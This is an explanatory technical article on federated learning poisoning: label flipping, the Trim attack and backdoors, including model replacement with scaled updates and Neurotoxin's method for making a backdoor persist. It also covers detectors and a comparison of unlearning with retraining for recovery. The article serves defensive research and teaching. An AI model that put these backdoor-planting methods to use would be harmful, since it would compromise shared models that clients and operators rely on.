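# Recovering a federated learning model after a poisoning attack: unlearning malicious clients' updates compared with retraining from scratch

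## How do malicious clients damage a federated model?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals and banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared global model. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk (Cao, Jia and colleagues, *FedRecover*, 2022).

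The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client arrived at its update. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore send harmful updates, which poison the global model when the server combines them with the other clients' updates in each round. Expelling the malicious clients stops the attack but does not repair the model. To repair it, the server can retrain from scratch, repeating the whole training on a fresh model with the remaining clients, or it can try to remove the malicious clients' influence from the existing model, which researchers call federated unlearning.

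### One round of training

A round has three steps. The server sends the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), to the clients. Each client then computes an update from that model and its own training data. In the simplest case the update is a gradient: it tells, for each parameter, in which direction and how steeply the client's error rises. Many systems let the client train for several passes over its data and send the total change instead. Finally the server combines all the updates and moves the global model:

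w(t+1) = w(t) − η · A(g1, ..., gn)

Here w(t) is the global model at the start of round t, gi is the update from client i in that round, and n is the number of clients. The aggregation rule A is the formula that combines the n updates into one. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how far the model moves. The server subtracts the combined update because gradients point towards higher error.

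Training repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Cao and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so small pushes in the same wrong direction add up.

### Aggregation rules

FedAvg, the standard aggregation rule, averages the clients' updates, weighting each by the client's share of the total training data. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are "robust" alternatives. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both for systems where some machines send arbitrary messages. Both treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the values the clients sent, while the trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest.

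Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data each send one number for a single parameter. Four are honest and send 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3. The table shows the result when the fifth client is malicious, and when the attacker also takes over one or two of the others.

| Values sent | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 100 | 22.4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 1000 | 202.4 | 4 | 3.7 |
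| 1, 2, 4, 100, 100 | 41.4 | 4 | 35.3 |
| 1, 2, 100, 100, 100 | 60.6 | 100 | 67.3 |

Under FedAvg, a single malicious client can shift the result as far as it wants by sending a large enough number. The median and the trimmed mean ignore the size of one extreme value, but its presence still shifts them, so both results lie above 3.

Robust rules also reduce accuracy somewhat when nobody attacks. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on MNIST without attackers and got a test error of 4% with the plain average and 6% with either the median or the trimmed mean.

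### The threat model

Most research on recovery makes the same assumptions about the attacker. The attacker controls some clients, either fake ones it has injected or real ones it has hijacked, and can make them send any update to the server. It does not control the server, the aggregation rule or the honest clients.

Papers differ on how much they assume the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge sees the data and updates of every client, while one with partial knowledge sees only those of the clients it controls. Fang and colleagues regard full knowledge as rare in practice and use it to estimate the worst case.

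Researchers usually assume that malicious clients make up less than half of the total because, according to Fang and colleagues, manipulating the model would be easy with half or more. The last row of the table shows this for the median, which the majority controls. Most of the 17 defences that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked in *SoK* also need an honest majority, and one of them, Bulyan, needs malicious clients to make up less than a quarter of the total.

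### Untargeted attacks: label flipping and the Trim attack

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. The simplest method is label flipping, in which a malicious client follows the protocol but trains on wrong labels. In Fang and colleagues' version, with L classes numbered from 0, label l becomes L − l − 1, so with ten digit classes, a picture of a 0 is labeled 9 and a picture of a 1 is labeled 8. The attacker needs no knowledge of anyone else's data but has little control over the resulting update.

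The Trim attack, which Fang and colleagues designed against the trimmed mean, constructs malicious updates directly instead of poisoning the training data. The attacker tries to shift the aggregate as far as possible against the direction in which honest training would take it. For each parameter, the attacker works out whether the global model's value would rise or fall in this round without an attack. If it would fall, all malicious clients send values slightly above the highest honest value. If it would rise, they send values slightly below the lowest.

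This works even against a rule that discards extreme values, as the first row of the table shows. The trimmed mean discards the malicious 100, but it must also discard a value from the other end, the honest 1. The remaining values, 2, 4 and 5, average 3.7 instead of 3, so the result moves in the attacker's direction even though the malicious value is gone. Sending 1000 instead of 100 would not shift the result further, so the attacker can stay close to the honest range, where its updates are harder to spot.

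An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess the direction from what its own clients would have computed honestly. Fang and colleagues found that with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, these guesses were correct for 76% of the parameters on average. In their MNIST experiments with the same numbers of clients, a neural network trained with the trimmed mean had 6% error without an attack, 7% under label flipping, 14% under the Trim attack with partial knowledge and 23% with full knowledge. With the median, label flipping did more harm, producing 16% error, but still less than the Trim attack, which produced 28% with partial knowledge and 32% with full knowledge.

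### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor attack teaches the model to give one attacker-chosen answer whenever the input carries a trigger, such as a small coloured mark in the corner of a picture, without changing how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, each malicious client copies its training inputs, adds the trigger to the copies, relabels them as the target class and trains on both the originals and the copies. Training on the originals keeps the model accurate on clean inputs.

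An update trained this way is one voice among many, and averaging dilutes it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, got around this by scaling the update up. Say the attacker has trained a backdoored model x and wants the server to end the round with exactly that. If the server takes a plain average of n updates, a malicious client sends

(n/η) · (w(t) − x)

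The server divides this update by n when averaging and multiplies it by the learning rate η, so both factors cancel. Subtracting what is left from w(t) gives x. The honest updates also contribute, but late in training they are small and largely offset one another, so the server's model ends up close to x. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, it required 8 malicious participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, compared with 400 when the attacker only poisoned training data.

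How much the scaling matters depends on the setting. Cao and colleagues multiplied malicious updates by 10 on MNIST, but on a dataset of shopping records they found similar success with any factor from 1 to 100. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) used factors of 5 and 10, which raised the attack's success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. Scaled updates are also outliers. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats one-off replacement as less realistic than a backdoor that malicious clients feed in gradually over many rounds. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later training overwrites it. Several persistent attackers probably do not need much scaling.

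### The damage before recovery

Papers in this literature often report two measures. Accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly, though some papers give the test error rate (one minus accuracy) instead. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Cao and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to that class, since the model would classify them that way even without a backdoor.

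In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both on poisoned models before trying to repair them with FAUN, their unlearning method. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and AG News (news texts in four classes). By default, 6 of 20 clients were malicious and the server used FedAvg, though they state these settings explicitly for MNIST. Their backdoor attack poisoned 10% of each malicious client's data, and they don't describe any scaling. All figures are percentages.

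| Dataset | Accuracy under Trim attack | ASR under backdoor attack | Clean accuracy under backdoor attack | Accuracy after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| AG News | 56.8 | 44.2 | 88.6 | 90.3 |

The Trim attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 53 percentage points and the MNIST model's by 27. The models had different architectures, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference, but *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls MNIST intrinsically robust. MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do, yet around 30% of the defence papers in its survey use no other dataset.

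The backdoor figures are more worrying because an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack to a server operator. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model assigned 88.2% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class, yet its accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, only 0.6 points below that of a model retrained without the malicious clients. On MNIST, the two models were equally accurate on clean pictures. Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor themselves, but in a real attack only the attacker has the trigger needed to measure it.

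In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor attack also succeeded often while lowering accuracy only slightly. Its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 74.2% across the defences, while accuracy averaged 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack.

Untargeted attacks are easier to notice, but not always during training. Fang and colleagues observed that the training error kept falling until convergence even when they attacked every round. There was no sudden jump to reveal the attack, but the final model was worse than it would have been without it.

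### Why robust rules fail against many attackers

Zhao and colleagues' figures come from FedAvg, which offers no protection. A robust aggregation rule would have reduced the damage. Fang and colleagues tested the Trim attack against several rules on a small subset of MNIST, giving the attacker full knowledge and again making 20 of 100 clients malicious. The error rose from 10% to 69% under the plain average, from 12% to 32% under the trimmed mean, and from 13% to 21% under the median.

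Yin and colleagues worked out what a robust rule can promise at best. For a mathematically convenient class of problems (strongly convex losses, with every client's data drawn from the same distribution), the error of the trimmed mean is at most of the order of

α/√s + 1/√(n·s)

where α is the malicious share of the clients, s is the number of training examples per client and n is the number of clients. They also proved that no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary statistical error and shrinks as more clients join. The first term is the price of the attackers. It grows in proportion to their share, and recruiting more clients does not reduce it if the share stays the same. Fang and colleagues add that the constants which such formulas leave out can matter a great deal in practice. In their own experiments the attacks began to bite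 at a malicious share of roughly 10–15%.

The trimmed mean fails completely when there are too many malicious clients. Cao and colleagues set it to discard 20 values at each end, out of 100 clients, and a backdoor attack on MNIST by 40 of those clients reached an ASR of 100%. Wherever all 40 malicious values lie on the same side of the honest ones, the rule removes 20 of them and keeps the other 20, which make up a third of the 60 values it averages. The same happens in the third row of the five-client table, where the trimmed mean jumps to 35.3. The server could trim more, but it does not know how many attackers there are, and Fang and colleagues found that heavier trimming slightly raises the error when there is no attack.

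Malicious updates are harder to detect when data are non-IID, meaning that they are distributed differently from client to client, because honest updates then vary more. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of each aggregation rule on MNIST, averaged over eight attacks that manipulate updates. With evenly distributed data and one gradient per client per round, accuracy was 91.9% for the median and 72.6% for the trimmed mean. With non-IID data, it fell to 52.3% and 39.8%, leaving the trimmed mean below plain averaging, at 47.0%. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* that existing defences struggle to tell an honest outlier from a malicious update. A rule strict enough to exclude attackers may therefore also exclude an honest client, such as a hospital with unusual patients.

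## Why does the damage remain after the malicious clients are removed?

Robust aggregation rules limit the harm from malicious updates in each round, but they leave the malicious clients in the system. The server can use a detector to try to identify and remove those clients, but this often takes several rounds, during which honest clients train on the poisoned model. Their updates then depend on the attack, so the server cannot clean the model just by discarding the malicious updates.

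### How detectors find malicious clients

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a detector that checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time. An honest client computes its gradient from the same data in every round, so the gradient changes in a fairly predictable way when the model changes. The server can therefore predict client i's update in round t:

ĝi(t) = gi(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

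The first term is the client's previous update, and the second corrects it for how far the global model has moved since then. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient responds to small changes in each parameter. It is too large to compute exactly for a neural network, so FLDetector approximates it from earlier rounds and uses the same approximation for all clients.

A malicious client designs its update to serve the attack, so the update tends to differ from the prediction. Honest updates differ from it too, because H is only an approximation and clients usually compute their gradients on a small random batch of data. A large error in one round is therefore weak evidence that a client is malicious. FLDetector averages each client's prediction error over several past rounds and then uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts values into groups, to separate the clients with large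 errors from the rest. The server then removes the suspected clients and restarts the training.

Other detectors compare the clients with one another. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including Auror, which also uses k-means, and LFighter, which clusters gradients from the model's output layer. These methods need most clients to be honest, and they work best when malicious updates look unusual.

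Backdoor updates often resemble honest ones because backdoor clients also train on clean data, and the remaining differences shrink as training converges (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024, *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*). Xu, Zhang and Hu tested Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines three measures of distance between updates, on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data. The filter failed completely, and the final model assigned nearly every image containing the trigger to the attacker's class.

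Their own detector, MASA, tests how each client's model behaves. The server rebuilds the model from the client's update and deliberately trains it to get worse on a small proxy dataset of clean examples. A backdoored model deteriorates faster. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the parameters carrying the backdoor do little on clean inputs, so this reverse training acts mainly on the others. The server adds up each model's loss along the way and calculates a score:

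ci = (xi − m) / σ

Here xi is the total loss of client i's model, m is the median of these totals and σ is their standard deviation. In the recommended setting, the server discards every update whose score is 1 or higher. With non-IID data, honest models also deteriorate at different speeds, so the server first blends each update with the average of all updates in a 70:30 ratio.

MASA runs before every aggregation without waiting for several rounds of evidence, so it can keep out most malicious updates. On non-IID CIFAR-10, with 4 of 20 clients malicious, it accepted 6.8% of the malicious updates on average, or about 27 of the 400 sent over 100 rounds. In a non-IID test, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 1% with 500 proxy images, but rose to 60% with 100 and to almost 100% with 50. Generated images worked about as well as real ones, but the server still needs enough of them, and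 they must resemble the clients' data.

Some methods depend on a longer history. SafeFL, the detector in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), builds its test data from the global models of many rounds. FLForensics, from *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), starts even later, with an input that the model has already misclassified. For each client it calculates

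si = −Σ αt · ∇ℓ(x, y; w(t)) · gi(t)

The sum runs over the stored rounds in which the client took part. x is the misclassified input, y is the attacker's label, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's loss on (x, y), and αt is the round's weight. The score is high if the client's updates repeatedly made the model more likely to predict y for x. FLForensics computes a similar score for an input that the attacker did not target and clusters the clients by both scores. It then flags the clusters whose updates disproportionately pushed the model towards predicting y for x. Because the procedure needs a misclassified input, it can begin only after the attack has damaged the model.

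### Why the server cannot simply roll back

A detector such as FLDetector gathers evidence over several rounds, but model replacement can install a backdoor in one. Cao and colleagues observe that malicious clients have often poisoned the model before a detector can confidently identify them.

Restoring an earlier copy of the model removes the damage only if that copy predates the attack, and Cao and colleagues point out that the server does not know in which round the attack began. It began no later than the round in which a detector flags the client, but the client may have attacked from the start or behaved honestly for hundreds of rounds first. The training record may not help either, since Fang and colleagues saw the training error keep falling while they attacked every round. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the malicious clients were active throughout, so the only clean copy was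 the untrained model, and restoring it means retraining from scratch.

### Honest updates computed on a poisoned model

A server that has stored every update might instead rebuild the model from the honest ones. The difficulty is that training is path-dependent: each client computes its update from the global model it has just received. Once a malicious update has changed that model, the honest clients respond to the changed version, and their responses shape the next one. Cao and colleagues express the resulting error in an equation:

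gi(t) = ḡi(t) + H · (ŵ(t) − w̄(t))

ḡi(t) is the update that honest client i sent in the original training, when it received the poisoned model w̄(t). ŵ(t) is the model at the same point of the recovery, and gi(t) is the update that the client would compute from it. H is again a Hessian, this time averaged along the straight line between the two models. The stored update is certain to be right only where the two models are identical, as they are at the very start. After that it lacks the second term, which FedRecover, Cao and colleagues' recovery method, tries to estimate.

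### A two-parameter example

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. The parameter a stands for ordinary accuracy, and b stands for a backdoor that clean data don't affect. Two honest clients have data that fit a = 1 best and carry no information about b, so each sends the gradient a − 1 for a and 0 for b. One malicious client sends 3 for a and −1 for b in every round, regardless of the model. The server takes the plain average of the gradients, multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.5, and subtracts the result from the parameters, so the attacker pushes a down and b up.

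In each round, the new values are

a(t+1) = a(t) − 0.5 · [2(a(t) − 1) + 3] / 3 = (2/3) · a(t) − 1/6

b(t+1) = b(t) + 1/6

The value of a falls towards −0.5, where each honest client would send −1.5 and together they would cancel the attacker's 3. After ten rounds, a has reached −0.49 and b has risen to 1.67. Without the attacker, a would have halved its distance to 1 in every round and b would have stayed at 0.

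| Model after | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds with the attacker | −0.49 | 1.67 |
| Retraining for ten rounds without the attacker | 0.999 | 0 |
| Replaying only the stored honest updates | 6.76 | 0 |
| Undoing the attacker's share of the poisoned model | 4.51 | 0 |
| Ten more honest rounds on the poisoned model | 0.9985 | 1.67 |

Replaying the stored honest updates overshoots badly. In a clean run, the honest gradients for the parameter *a* shrink as the model approaches its goal, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and so on. In the poisoned run they grow from −1 to −1.17, −1.28 and eventually almost −1.5, because they are counteracting the attack. The ten stored gradients add up to −13.5, compared with −2.0 in a clean run. Multiplied by the learning rate, they move *a* by 6.76. Once the malicious updates are removed, nothing offsets the extra correction in the honest gradients, so that correction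 becomes an error.

Undoing the attacker's share leaves the same problem. The attacker lowered a by 0.5 in each round, or 5 in total, so the server adds 5 to −0.49 and gets 4.51. The model still contains the honest clients' updates that counteracted the attack. Their effect is slightly smaller than in the replay because the original average divided their sum by three instead of two. Removing the attacker's ten contributions of 1/6 to b returns it to exactly 0, because the honest clients never reacted to b.

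Continued honest training has the opposite effect. It halves the remaining error in a each round, and after ten rounds a is 0.9985, almost the same as after retraining. It does not change b, because the honest gradient for b is 0 whatever b's value.

Accuracy damage and backdoors therefore need different repairs. Training on clean data corrects the parameters that matter for accuracy, but the server has to remove a backdoor deliberately if that training doesn't change the parameters behind it. The server can also combine the two repairs. If it undoes the attacker's share and then runs ten honest rounds, a ends at 1.003 and b at 0.

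In the same example, suppose the malicious client starts attacking only in round 6. If the server knows this, it can restore the model from the end of round 5, where a is 0.97 and b is 0, and lose almost nothing. If it instead restores the model from the end of round 8, b is 0.5 and honest training will not lower it, so part of the backdoor remains. Restoring a model from before the end of round 5 would also remove the backdoor, but it would require extra rounds of training.

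### Where a neural network differs

Accuracy and the backdoor are less separate in a real network than in the example. Xu and colleagues note that some parameters can serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Romandini and colleagues measured which weights each client influenced in one layer of an image network after a single round and found considerable overlap between clients. Honest training can therefore disturb a backdoor to some extent, and removing the attacker's contribution to the weights can also reduce accuracy.

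The example also simplifies by having the attacker send the same gradients in every round, whereas a client that trains on triggered pictures usually sends smaller updates as the model learns the backdoor. The honest clients' error in the example has a single lowest point, and training returns to it from anywhere. But training a neural network can end at many different points, and a large overshoot may leave the model in a region from which further training does not easily recover. Finally, the server in the example can calculate the attacker's share only because it used a plain average. Under the median or the trimmed mean, a malicious value can change which honest values the rule selects, so there is no separate contribution to subtract.

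The opposing updates to a have a counterpart in real networks. According to Romandini and colleagues, once a poisoned model has converged, honest and malicious clients both send near-zero updates for the weights on which they agree. For the contested weights, their updates can still point in opposite directions. The global model can therefore be nearly stationary while honest clients send large updates that only make sense when the attacker is present.

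### Replaying stored updates in real networks

Cao and colleagues tested the replay as a baseline for FedRecover, calling it "historical-information-only". The server started from a freshly initialised model and applied the remaining clients' stored updates round by round, using the original aggregation rule, so the clients had no work to do. The tests covered four datasets and three aggregation rules, after both the Trim attack and a backdoor attack. The recovered models performed little better than random guessing, which on a ten-class dataset such as MNIST means an error of about 90%.

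This is the failure we would expect from the example, although the experiment does not separate the honest clients' resistance from other possible causes. Removing any client, even an honest one, changes the path of training, and the mismatch between the model and the stored updates can then grow over hundreds of rounds. If the server replayed all the stored updates, including the malicious ones, it would reproduce the poisoned model, so the updates themselves are not faulty.

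A rough correction may not be enough either. Cao and colleagues also tried using FLDetector's shared Hessian for recovery and found that the model's accuracy could still be close to random guessing. An approximation that is good enough to tell clients apart can be too crude to rebuild the model, because errors in rebuilding carry over from one round to the next.

### How long a backdoor survives honest training

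The last option is to keep the poisoned model, expel the malicious clients and continue training. Researchers call the gradual loss of the attacker's influence natural forgetting. In the example, b never changes. Xu and colleagues' observation about backdoor parameters suggests why something similar might happen in a network. If these parameters have little effect on clean inputs, they have little effect on the honest clients' error, so their gradients barely change these parameters.

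Attackers can make a backdoor last longer by confining malicious updates to the parameters that later honest updates are least likely to overwrite. The Neurotoxin attack, which Xu and colleagues included in their tests, does this by changing only the 75% of parameters that mattered least in the previous round's combined update.

Romandini and colleagues tested natural forgetting directly, as a comparison for FedUP, which prunes suspicious weights and then continues training. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20 clients, of which between 30% and just under half were malicious. Each malicious client put a small white square on 10% of its pictures. Measured against the attackers' labels, the models' accuracy on the malicious data was 73% to 93% before any repair and 1% to 4% after retraining from scratch.

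Romandini and colleagues removed the malicious clients and let the honest ones continue training for ten rounds without pruning. Some of the attackers' influence disappeared early on, but part of it remained at the end. More of it disappeared when the data was non-IID. They attribute this to the greater variety of honest updates, which change more parameters and so overwrite more of the attackers' influence. When all clients have similar data, their updates mostly reinforce what the model has already learned.

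The test of natural forgetting lasted only ten rounds, while retraining from scratch took between 23 and 56 rounds in the same settings, so we cannot tell whether forgetting would have finished before retraining did. Romandini and colleagues accept that natural forgetting can eventually achieve what FedUP does, but they expect it to take many more rounds, especially once the model has converged and honest clients' updates have become small.

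Enough clean training can remove a backdoor, at least on MNIST. Cao and colleagues assumed that the server had clean examples and trained poisoned models on them for 100 passes. With about 1,000 examples, the error and attack success rate came close to FedRecover's. Those examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data. When the distribution differed, the repaired models were much less accurate.

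A server that relies on forgetting also cannot directly detect when the forgetting is complete, because it lacks the trigger needed to measure the ASR.

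## What does retraining from scratch achieve, and what does it cost?

Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because the server discards the poisoned model instead of trying to clean it. If the detector has found every malicious client, the retrained model will not contain the backdoor, even if the trigger is unknown. However, the honest clients have to repeat all their training.

### The procedure and its guarantee

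The server expels the detected clients, starts from an untrained model and trains it with the remaining clients. Cao and colleagues keep all other settings from the original training, including the number of rounds T, the learning rate, the batch size and the aggregation rule.

Retraining starts from an untrained model, which the malicious clients have not influenced. The honest clients compute their first updates from that model and their own data, so those updates and the next model are clean, and the same is true in every later round. Retraining also removes the indirect damage that made the stored honest updates useless, because the honest clients never compute updates from a poisoned model. *FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to justify reusing any part of the training that a removed client did not affect.

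Researchers judge other methods by how close they come to this result. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) calls retraining the "gold standard", and *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists performance similar to a retrained model's as the first target of unlearning.

### What retraining does not guarantee

Retraining from scratch is guaranteed to remove the malicious clients' influence only if the detector identified all of them. A malicious client that it missed takes part in the retraining and can attack in every round. If the detector wrongly expelled an honest client, the new model is trained without that client's data, which matters most when no other client has similar data.

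Retraining also keeps the weaknesses of the aggregation rule. Cao and colleagues varied how unevenly they distributed the MNIST images among clients, on a scale where 0.1 is even and 1 is the most uneven. At 0.9, the retrained models had relatively high error even though the server had removed all the attackers. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the aggregation rules being inaccurate on such data even without an attack.

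Retraining twice from scratch with the same remaining clients produces different models, because the initial parameters and the batches are usually random, and many servers pick a random subset of clients in each round. *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines unlearning in terms of distributions of models. The distribution that an unlearning method produces may differ from the one that retraining produces by at most a small number ε.

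Nobody can estimate a distribution over millions of parameters from a few training runs, so papers mostly compare accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues report the accuracy of their retrained models with a margin of at most 0.09 percentage points. A gap of that size between a recovered model and a retrained one could easily be due to chance. Even if the two models are equally accurate, the recovered one may still contain a backdoor.

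### What it costs

Retraining requires every remaining client to compute and send an update in all T rounds. Cao and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds on their two image datasets and for 1,000 on shopping and activity records. In Romandini and colleagues' experiments, retraining took only 19 to 75 rounds.

These numbers are hard to compare because a round involves different amounts of work in the two studies. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, each client processed one batch per round, which is 32 images on MNIST. A client had 600 images on average, so 2,000 rounds amount to about 107 passes over its data. In Romandini and colleagues' backdoor tests, each client made three passes over its data per round, and retraining took 23 to 56 rounds, or 69 to 168 passes. Relative to the size of its dataset, a client did a similar amount of computation in both studies, but it communicated with the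 server at least 35 times as often in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Honest clients may also no longer be available for retraining. Liu, Jiang and colleagues point out that many clients leave a federated system while new ones join, which makes it hard to call back past participants. If an honest client has left, retraining loses its data, as it would if the server had expelled the client.

The server has no clean model until retraining finishes, and Romandini and colleagues note that clients cannot safely use the compromised one before then. Liu, Xu and colleagues say that real-world models usually take weeks to train, so the interruption could be long. If the detector finds another malicious client after the retraining, the server has to retrain from scratch again.

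### Fewer rounds with more local work

One way to save communication is to let each client train on several batches before it sends its update. Cao and colleagues tested this on MNIST after a Trim attack, using the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. They considered a model converged once its test error fell by no more than 0.1% over the past 20 rounds, and compared the resources used up to that point with those FedRecover used.

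Retraining with up to about 30 batches per round still needed more communication than FedRecover. With 50, it needed 35% less communication, but clients did more than 30 times as much computation. For example, if FedRecover needs 100 one-batch updates from a client, retraining needs 65 rounds of 50 batches, or 3,250 batches in total.

This trade-off could suit a bank with its own data centre and a slow connection but be a poor choice for a phone running on battery.

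### Retraining only the affected groups

The server can also prepare for removals before training begins by dividing the clients into groups, or shards. Each group trains its own model and exchanges nothing with the others. A malicious client then affects only its own group's model, so the server can keep the other groups' models.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Federated Unlearning via Isolated and Coded Sharding*, calculate the expected cost of removing K clients at once from S groups:

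cost = S · C · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

C is the work needed to repair one group. Any one removed client is outside a given group with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K are outside it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. Repairing every group would take S · C, and the rest of the formula is the share of that work the server should expect to do. The table gives this share for 10 and 20 groups.

| Malicious clients removed | 10 groups | 20 groups |
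|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% |

Sharding works well when one client leaves, but much less well after a typical simulated attack. With 20 malicious clients, the default in Cao and colleagues' MNIST tests, using ten groups would save the server only 12% of the retraining work. The formula assumes that malicious clients are assigned to groups at random. An attacker who can place one client in each of the ten groups needs only ten clients to eliminate the saving. Cao and colleagues reject sharding for recovery partly for this reason and partly because the server would have to change how it trains from the start.

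More groups would reduce the expected amount of retraining, but smaller groups are easier for attackers to control. If the server divides 100 clients into groups of five, three malicious clients in the same group form a majority and control its median.

Lin and colleagues' own method only partly retrains the affected groups. It starts from the remaining clients' stored models, shortens their local training and uses the stored models to scale the new updates, so it is closer to the methods that reuse old updates. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) fully retrains the affected groups while the other groups continue their normal training. But it caps the number of removal requests, and a large attack might exceed that cap.

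Separate groups also leave the server with several models instead of one. Wen and colleagues' FedShard solves this by merging the groups in stages until one group contains all clients. When a client leaves, the server retrains only the groups that contained it, one per stage.

For example, 27 clients might start in nine groups of three, merge into three groups of nine and finish as one group of 27. If every stage has the same number of rounds and one unit of work is one client training for one stage, full retraining takes 27 × 3 = 81 units. Removing one client means retraining only the groups that included it, which takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 units, so it is about twice as fast. If the attacker has one client in each of the nine starting groups, every group has to retrain and the saving disappears.

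Wen and colleagues found that FedShard was 1.3 to 6.2 times faster than retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10 with 512 clients, it took 3,361 seconds on average, compared with 13,459 for full retraining. In a test with 32 clients, simple merging of client groups made accuracy collapse after each stage. FedShard avoids this by combining groups whose updates point in different directions and by adjusting the number of rounds in each group. It reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary FedAvg. When FedShard removes a client, it keeps the original groups and the number of rounds for each, which malicious updates may have influenced even though none of those updates enters the new model.

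### Rapid retraining

Liu, Xu and colleagues retrain with all the remaining clients but try to make the model converge in fewer rounds. Their method takes larger steps where the curvature is low, meaning where the gradient changes slowly, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every parameter.

Instead of computing the Hessian, the clients estimate the curvature from the products of their gradients (the Fisher information matrix) and keep only the diagonal, which has one number per parameter. Apart from a factor for the batch size, each local training step is

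w ← w − η · m / v

where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of the curvature estimates. The averages make the steps steadier. The server stores no old updates and starts from a fresh model, so rapid retraining offers the same guarantee as ordinary retraining. Its speed also does not depend on how the attackers are spread over the clients.

In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the method needed fewer rounds than ordinary retraining, and each round took about as long. It was 7.1 times faster on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, a set of portrait photographs, the paper gives the speed-up as 9.1 times in one place and 9.6 times in another. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary retraining on all four datasets.

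These tests had only ten clients with evenly distributed data, and they deleted 0.5% to 2% of the training examples rather than removing attackers. Liu, Xu and colleagues also compared their method with plain gradient descent. Their method uses running averages from Adam, a standard optimiser that Romandini and colleagues' clients already use, so its advantage over a well-tuned system may be smaller. A server that had used the faster method in the original training would gain nothing from it during recovery.

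### How researchers measure the cost of recovery

The simplest measure is the number of recovery rounds, which are the training rounds a method needs with the remaining clients before the model is usable again. Romandini and colleagues compare this number with the rounds retraining takes in the same setting. The comparison is fair only if clients do the same amount of work per round in both cases.

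Cao and colleagues measure the average client cost saving instead. For one client, it is

saving = (T − Tr) / T · 100%

where Tr is the number of rounds in which the server asks the client to compute an update. A client that takes part in 200 of 2,000 rounds saves 90%, and averaging over all remaining clients gives the reported figure. It leaves out the server's own work and depends on the choice of T. If retraining would already have converged after 1,000 rounds, the real saving in this example is 80%.

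Wall-clock time is the time until the recovered model is ready, including the server's work. Papers often report it as a speed-up, the time for retraining divided by the time for the method being tested. Wall-clock time depends on the hardware, and researchers often simulate the whole system. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single server with one graphics card, so their times do not show how much delay slow phones and poor connections would add in a real system.

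Some papers also test whether the model retains information about the removed clients' data. A membership inference attack uses a model's output for an example to predict whether the example was in the training data, since models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The membership inference success rate is how often the attack correctly identifies the removed clients' examples as training data. Wen and colleagues report a related measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of the attack's positive predictions that are correct with the share of training examples it identifies. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score was 91.4 before the removal and 34.2 after full retraining.

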